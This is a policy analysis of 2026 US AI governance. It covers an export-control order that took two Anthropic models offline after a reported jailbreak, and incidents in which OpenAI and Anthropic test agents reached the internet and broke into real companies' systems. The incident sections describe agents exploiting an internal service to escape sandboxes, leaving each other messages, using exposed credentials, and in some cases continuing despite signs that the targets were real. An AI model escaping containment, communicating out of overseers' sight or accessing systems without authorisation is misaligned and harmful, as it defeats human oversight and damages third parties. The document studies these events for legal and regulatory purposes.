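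A law could make developers publish who qualifies and why. The June order lets participating developers work with the government to select trusted partners, but A&O Shearman notes that it sets no selection criteria. The companies' own criteria give them wide discretion. OpenAI, for example, considers an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could justify almost any decision. Clearer rules would make it harder for developers to favour their best customers, or for officials to shut out companies they dislike. Impostors would also learn what to prepare, but Anthropic already publishes its list of acceptable evidence.

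Appeals would help defenders whom a developer rejects or removes by mistake. American drug law offers a rough precedent. The government must normally offer doctors a hearing before revoking their registration to prescribe controlled drugs, but it can suspend the registration immediately if there is an imminent danger. A similar rule would let a developer cut off a suspicious account at once and justify the decision afterwards. A company could hardly be neutral about its own decisions, so someone else should hear the appeals. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing, and that proposal could be a starting point for an appeals body.

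Congress could also guarantee critical infrastructure operators a place in staged access programs. The June order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but developers take part voluntarily and the order rules out a compulsory licensing scheme, so a hospital can't insist on access. Even with access, it might lack the staff to use the model, and a poorly protected hospital account would be an attractive target for thieves. Guaranteeing these organizations a service from CISA or a vetted security firm would probably do more good than guaranteeing them direct access.

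In August, a group of senators called for a law on evaluating models, but that law would still leave developers to choose the users. Writing the current tiers into law would be a mistake, though, because Anthropic went from a list of invited partners to three application tiers in six months. Congress could instead leave the details of the tiers to the companies and require any developer that restricts a model to publish its criteria, give reasons for refusals and accept outside review.

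## What happened when Washington restricted access in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after two weeks, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The department used export controls, which regulate what American companies may send abroad. Congress had passed no law on withdrawing AI models.

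### From launch to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June and gave vetted partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) and told Anthropic about it.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials that day about another matter. When he mentioned the jailbreak, they suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy told Bessent that other developers' models were also a concern. At least five more companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

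The two sides give different accounts of what happened on Friday. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source says the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). These accounts may be partly compatible, since officials could have talked to Anthropic for hours without explaining much.

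Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence to provide the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

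### What was the government worried about?

Anthropic assumed that Amazon's jailbreak was the reason for the directive. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much milder technique, which consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws. It had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Asking the model to repair the hospital booking program would also reveal a vulnerability, because the model can't add the missing check without showing where it was missing.

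Anthropic later acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic had by then tried the same tasks on other models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers lost very little when Fable went offline, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who called the government's response wildly disproportionate, had also reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request.

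Officials had a reasonable argument for caution. They had known about the jailbreak for a day, and somebody might have extended it to more dangerous tasks. Anthropic itself expected people to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But this argument applies to every developer's models, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber skills.

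Officials were also worried about who already had Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied this. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

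This second worry explains parts of the order that the jailbreak does not. Mythos 5 users were supposed to have fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards was no reason to restrict them. A rule based on nationality also makes more sense if the fear is foreign spying. The jailbreak was probably the trigger for the order but not the whole reason for it.

### The security experts' letter

On Sunday 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and other security leaders published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. More than 80 people had signed it when a Reuters story about it ran in the Miami Herald. By Tuesday, nearly 150 had signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

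The signatories wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", the Associated Press reported. Many signatories regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits. They argued that the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review and that attackers, unlike defenders, do not obey restrictions, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

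The experts were right that other models could do this kind of work, but Mythos Preview had beaten GPT-5.5 on the AI Security Institute's practice company network that May. Anthropic was also telling customers that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws "more effectively than any other model". Some signatories worked for companies with a stake in the outcome, such as Nvidia, a launch partner in Anthropic's access programme. The experts' argument is stronger for Fable than for Mythos, because the relevant question for Fable is what the jailbreak added to tools attackers already had.

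### When is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that a general rule would normally need. Just Security notes that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

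Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule generally exempts lawful permanent residents. So if Anthropic gave a model's weights to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, it would probably be exporting them to Canada.

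The law is much less clear if the same engineer works for a Texas hospital and asks Fable to check the booking program. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the engineer receives only an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" of the model is a considerable stretch. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and in three earlier opinions it had treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export control, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked the power to do so itself.

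The government could reply that access may amount to a slow release of the technology because it makes distillation possible. But the export rules don't treat giving someone a finished program as a deemed export of its source code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct it from the program. The government could also argue that an answer is itself controlled technology if it contains the information needed for, say, a cyberattack tool. That might justify controls on some answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any such tool.

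Even if access counts as an export, a power aimed at particular countries' intelligence services is an odd basis for a worldwide rule. Mayer Brown calls this use of the power unprecedented. Lawyers disagreed about how weak the order was legally. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought there was at least a plausible legal framework, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

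Anthropic complied and negotiated. The legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada and sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so there was little left for a court to block.

### Why a nationality rule shut out Americans too

An online service may have a user's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these proves nationality. The order covered everyone abroad, and a location check could have identified most of those users. But it also covered foreigners in the United States, and a location check could not distinguish a French student in Boston from an American classmate. Nationality is even harder to check for users who reach Fable through a business customer, because a company that builds Fable into its own product may send thousands of people's requests through one account, and Anthropic has no direct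 contact with those people. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, potentially including researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

Restricting access by nationality was also a poor remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal can use one as easily as a foreign criminal can. If Anthropic had been able to identify its foreign users, it could have kept Fable online for Americans in the United States without fixing the jailbreak. The order dealt with the jailbreak only because Anthropic could not apply the rule as written.

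### Who lost access

The order was aimed at foreigners, but parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that the agency's red teams had been authorised to use Mythos through Anthropic's partner programme. The agency may have kept access to earlier versions under other arrangements. The NSA had reportedly pushed for export controls, so it may have lost access because of a policy it supported.

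Foreign partners waited longest to regain access to Mythos 5. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the model's licence requirement, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations. Four days later the government had lifted the controls, but Anthropic was still working with it on access for other partners, including those abroad. The government therefore kept some influence over who got the model after its legal order had ended. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that the order was not deliberately aimed at Europe. That seems right, since Americans lost access on the same night, but a European hospital would have been cut off whatever the order's intent.

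There is no public evidence that the shutdown prevented an attack, or that an attacker got into a system because a defender had lost Mythos. Either could have happened without anyone being able to prove it. Defenders did lose up to 18 days of work with these models, though they could still use older ones.

### How the controls ended

The 26 June letter largely replaced the nationality test with a list of organisations that could give Mythos 5 to their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff could also use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable remained restricted, even though it had more safeguards. This makes some sense because the government could check a short list of Mythos users but not the general public.

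According to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Amodei took a hands-off role in the talks with Commerce, and co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, the case for the shutdown looks weaker.

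Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, citing three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing them and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

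### The Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic

Months before the June order, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The department wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The designation barred the military from using Anthropic's models and defence contractors from using them on Pentagon work. The administration also told all federal agencies to stop using the models.

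Agencies did not apply this consistently. According to Axios, the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos in April, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. The designation left private customers free to use Claude for other work, but the June order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's action in court, with mixed results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by a vote of two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain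 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

There is little evidence that officials issued the June order to punish Anthropic. Amazon and other companies raised the alarm, and the Commerce Department settled within three weeks. The earlier dispute still made the order look like another punishment, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that view by celebrating it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out "forever". Hostility may have made officials quicker to act and less willing to believe Anthropic.

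### What Congress learned, and when

Congress had no part in the decision. Six days after the order, four House members, two from each party, were still relying on press accounts and conversations with experts to work out what kind of order it was. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) put 12 questions to Lutnick and asked for answers by 26 June. The members asked when officials had first raised concerns with Anthropic, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law sets out for identifying emerging technologies. It is not clear whether Lutnick replied.

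In July, after the controls had ended, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler answered some questions about them at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on the bureau's budget. Kessler said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm that Jassy had raised the alarm, and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Members would have needed to see the evaluation to compare it with CAISI's reported praise for the safeguards.

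Democrats Pramila Jayapal and Gregory Meeks objected to making policy case by case through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the policies of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before funding more enforcement. BIS was seeking $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, which gave the committee some leverage, but only after the bureau had acted.

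### Acting without a dedicated law

The government got two models taken offline within five hours of sending a letter, so it did not need a new statute to act quickly. But the letter worked only because the developer still controlled the weights and chose to comply, and a company that went straight to court instead might have won.

A dedicated law could have let officials order Anthropic to fix the jailbreak, or suspend Fable alone, without involving anyone's nationality. It could also have required officials to state their evidence and given Anthropic a way to contest it. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process, and Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards. Even under a good law, someone would still have had to test whether the jailbreak was dangerous. Anthropic published a comparison with older models on 30 June,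 but it would have been more useful before the shutdown.

The order also changed how companies see requests that are supposed to be voluntary. On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would limit its new GPT-5.6 models to government-approved partners. In July, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

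## What did the break-ins by AI agents show about existing law?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. A person who knowingly did the same would have committed a federal crime. But the main American hacking law punishes intentional break-ins, and there is no public evidence that anyone at either company asked for a break-in. The victims would probably do better with a civil claim for negligence, although such a claim would be new.

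The June export controls would not have prevented these break-ins, because the developers were running the models themselves.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran them in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents reached the internet through flaws in an internal service connected to the sandboxes. They also used that service to leave each other messages. They then searched other companies' systems for help with the test. Between 10 and 12 July they got into Hugging Face, partly with login details that people had left exposed online. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

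Before breaking into Hugging Face, the agents had entered an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud service. According to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Lieu's office, the agents used exposed logins on at least four publicly available services.

The design of the test contributed to the break-in. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. It also found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

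Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion the next day, nine days after they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and announced this publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, agents overloaded the internal service and caused an outage. The leaders who responded did not know what the earlier activity meant, so OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing.

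### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude had entered real systems belonging to three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left the connection open.

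| Model | What it did | Once there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used login details from a security company | Considered the possibility but concluded that it was in a simulation |
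| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application | Stopped |

The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so they might never have learned of the break-ins without Anthropic's review.

### Why hacking law fits badly

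The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Hugging Face had not authorised the agents to enter its servers, so the lack of authorisation would be easy to prove. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a human who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to break into another organisation's systems would be committing a crime.

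The difficulty is finding someone who had the necessary intent. Prosecutors can't charge a model, so they would have to charge an employee or the company. A company can be criminally liable for what its employees do on its behalf, but that liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The comparison shows how serious the conduct was. But substituting an employee also adds intent, which the real case lacks because the law does not recognise intent in an AI agent.

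The agents' written reasoning does not solve this problem. One OpenAI agent wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", which would be damning evidence if a human had written it. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, argues that an agent's awareness that it is acting on real systems may affect how investigators judge the company's supervision, but does not by itself settle the question of legal intent.

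Prosecutors would therefore need to know what the staff knew. Justice Department policy requires them to be ready to prove that a defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Suppose an engineer tells an agent to attack a copy of the hospital booking program, and the agent gets out and copies records from the real hospital. The engineer intended to attack only the copy. The case would be much stronger if the engineer had watched the agent enter the real hospital's system and let it continue. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the current CFAA for these incidents.

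In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a company could still be liable under the Act if it switched off a capable model's safeguards and tested it on a system with a route to the internet. They rely on a provision that covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". But recklessness there applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, so the original problem remains.

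The precedents they cite have a similar weakness, because Robert Morris and Porsche both meant their software to reach other people's machines, whereas OpenAI did not send its agents to Hugging Face. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Morris, whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction. In 2021 a court let a car owner's claim against Porsche proceed after a remote software update had caused unintended damage.

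Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might break into other systems. Companies have since reported more cases. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that by the end of September, AI firms had disclosed that their models had hacked government websites as well as other companies. Kajunju's argument is a good one for recklessness but weaker for the CFAA, which requires intent, because a company can know that an agent might break in somewhere without intending it to.

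Prosecutors would have the same difficulty if they accused staff of helping the agent commit a crime, because this kind of liability requires deliberate participation, according to Just Security. President Trump's June executive order told the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI for illegal access, but an order can't change what prosecutors have to prove.

### Could the victims sue?

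A negligence claim does not require proof of intent, but the victim generally has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused foreseeable harm. As break-ins become more common, it becomes easier to argue that the harm was foreseeable, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

OpenAI's own report would help Hugging Face make this case. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on models it was telling to attack software, and it resumed testing weeks after one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet. OpenAI could reply that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the earlier activity. That is a reasonable defence against an accusation of intent but a poor one against negligence, because a careful company would have made sure those leaders knew.

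The case against Anthropic is less clear. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic had not seen earlier break-ins of this kind, and it believed the test environment was closed. It could also blame Irregular, or argue that victims with weak passwords share responsibility. But Anthropic says that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Lowenstein Sandler warns that the evidence in such cases is spread among parties with different interests in how to interpret it.

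Victims might also struggle to recover their costs. Courts in many states do not award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, and much of the cost of a break-in is staff time spent on investigation and repairs. A patient whose treatment went wrong because an agent had disabled a hospital's systems would have a stronger claim. The CFAA lets victims sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion, but they have to show that someone violated the Act, which again requires intent.

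Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes him as calling this "probably a decent framework". The comparison may imply a stricter rule than Nelson meant, because American courts generally hold a tiger's owner liable for the harm it does even if the owner locked the cage carefully. Ohm urged Congress to adopt this rule, known as strict liability, for AI developers. Victims would not have to prove that a developer had been careless, but developers would have to pay even for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented.

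Contract law would probably help the victims less, because it mainly covers people who made an agreement. Anthropic's contract with Irregular may determine how those two companies share the costs, but the three organisations that Claude entered were not parties to it. Hugging Face could try to rely on its terms of service if OpenAI had accepted them. Contracts will matter more when a business runs an agent it bought from a developer, since the purchase agreement can specify who pays for damage.

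The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act without a lawsuit from a victim. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and the commission does not have to prove intent. A deception case would need a misleading claim, for example about how securely a company tests its models. For an unfairness case, the FTC would have to show that a practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh. Most of Hugging Face's users could not have prevented the break-in, but the known harm to them is small. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It normally obtains an order first and seeks penalties if the company breaks it.

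### Letters and bills in Congress

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", and six House members from both parties proposed mandatory independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026).

On 10 August, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to OpenAI to ask how it monitors agents during tests and whether the models had evaded its controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*, they also cited a report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. In a separate letter, 22 members asked Anthropic what safety protocols it had introduced since the break-ins. A negligence case would depend heavily on the answers to these questions.

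Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a major AI bill. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September. A containment duty could avoid the problem of intent, because a regulator would only have to establish whether the developer had kept its agents isolated. But Anthropic believed its tests were isolated, so a rule that only required isolation might have changed little. A better rule would require developers to try to break out of their own test environments before using them, and to monitor every test as it runs.

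In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced a bill to create security standards for AI agents, according to *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026).

Senator Josh Hawley, who had opened an investigation of OpenAI, argued at the subcommittee hearing he chaired on 30 September that agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should be responsible for the damage. Sam Altman declined to attend, and OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday. By the next day, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The plan Hawley had announced would make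 developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. This standard fits the incidents much better than intent does, and a developer that ran a similar test today could hardly say it was unaware of the risk. But a recklessness standard could discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and under a criminal law those records could become evidence against its staff. Congress could make companies less reluctant to look by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency.

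Hawley also had little support from other Republicans on the subcommittee, most of whom emphasised competition with China. The day before the hearing, the White House had announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which were not legally binding, though Trump called them "morally binding".

### The hearing of 2 December

Two House Oversight subcommittees, chaired by Republicans Nancy Mace of South Carolina and Eric Burlison of Missouri, held a joint hearing about the incidents on 2 December. The House Oversight Committee (2026) lists the hearing as *Defend, Detect, Disclose*. Another House subcommittee plans an open hearing on 10 December about the country's readiness for a major AI incident.

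Morgan Plummer, of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress to require developers to check how well their strongest models can carry out cyberattacks before releasing those models. Developers would also have to report serious incidents to federal regulators and give independent evaluators enough access to check the safeguards. Democrats on the committee also wanted new rules. Maxwell Frost said companies could not call their models "too strong or unpredictable to control" while leaving gaps in their own systems.

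Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist now at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, told members that the incidents "trace back to human decisions". People had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the tests, and he argued that the law can already require them to take reasonable care. Burlison agreed that Congress should try existing law first, and pointed to laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised computer access.

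Chilson is right about the causes, since both companies' reports describe ordinary human mistakes, such as an open internet connection and a warning that did not reach the right people. But such mistakes support a negligence claim or an FTC investigation much more than they support Burlison's examples of fraud, theft and hacking, which generally require intent. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Chilson was also open to a new, clearly defined duty to reduce grave risks if current law gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophes.

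Another problem with relying on existing law is that a victim cannot sue over a break-in it does not know about. The organisations that Anthropic reached did not know about the break-ins. This is a strong argument for Plummer's reporting requirement, even if negligence law is otherwise good enough.

The incidents are weaker evidence for compulsory testing before release, because the break-ins happened during tests. Requiring more tests without also requiring secure test environments could lead to more break-ins. A rule tied to release might not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI built it only for internal research. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover what companies do with advanced models internally. Covering these incidents would mean regulating a model from when its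 developer starts training and testing it, months before any customer could use it.

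## What must developers report, and to whom?

California is the only US state that currently requires developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Under all three laws, if a thief steals a model's weights, or a developer's AI agents break into another company's systems, the developer generally has to report it only if somebody dies or is physically injured. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would remove that condition. Neither the state laws nor the bill would require a developer whose model finds a flaw in a piece of software to tell the software's maker.

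### Capabilities, incidents and flaws

A developer may learn that its new model is unusually good at hacking, that something has gone wrong with a model, or that someone else's software has a flaw. Different people need to know about each, and some need to know much sooner than others.

If a model can find flaws like the one in the hospital booking program across thousands of other programs, the agencies that defend networks and the companies that maintain widely used software need weeks or months of warning. They have to get access to the model and prepare to write and install many patches. The report can be fairly general. A statement that a model writes working browser exploits in half of its attempts is useful to a security agency and gives an attacker very little help.

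Incidents are more urgent. If someone steals a model's weights, investigators have the best chance of tracing the thief in the first hours or days. If an agent has entered a hospital's servers, the hospital needs to know whose agent it was, what it took and whether it is still there. A report two weeks later could help officials understand what happened, but by then the hospital will probably have investigated on its own.

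The booking program's maker most needs to know about the flaw, a missing ownership check, and should be told privately and soon. Telling a government first is risky because a central store of unpatched flaws would attract thieves, and an intelligence agency might want to keep some of the flaws for spying. Security researchers have established customs for reporting flaws to software makers, but US law generally doesn't require a finder to follow them. Anthropic's 135-day limit on keeping a flaw private, for example, is company policy.

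### The federal duty that ended in 2025

The federal government used to require reports about capabilities. President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The order covered companies that were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They had to give the Commerce Department the results of their safety tests, including tests of hacking ability, and explain how they protected the model's weights. In September 2024 the department proposed making these reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump cancelled the order in January 2025.

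That duty began during training, so officials could have learned about a dangerous model long before any customer used it. The executive order of June 2026 also aims to inform the government about such models early, but developers' participation is voluntary.

### California's law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) kept the 10²⁶ threshold. Anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model above it is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

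Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also assess the risks of using their models internally. They send a summary of any such assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally every three months, according to the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

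A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as theft or murder, without meaningful human oversight
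- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition fits hacking poorly. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which caused about $10 billion in damage according to a White House assessment, would have been large enough to qualify, but most attacks on a single hospital would not be. An attack that people direct may also fall outside the definition, even if a model does most of the work, because a state-sponsored group's approval of each important step could count as meaningful human oversight. The definition lists helping someone build a biological weapon, but not a cyber weapon.

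The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these:

- unauthorised access to the weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

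A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but officials can pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary of the reports that doesn't identify the companies.

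The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty section applies only to large ones.

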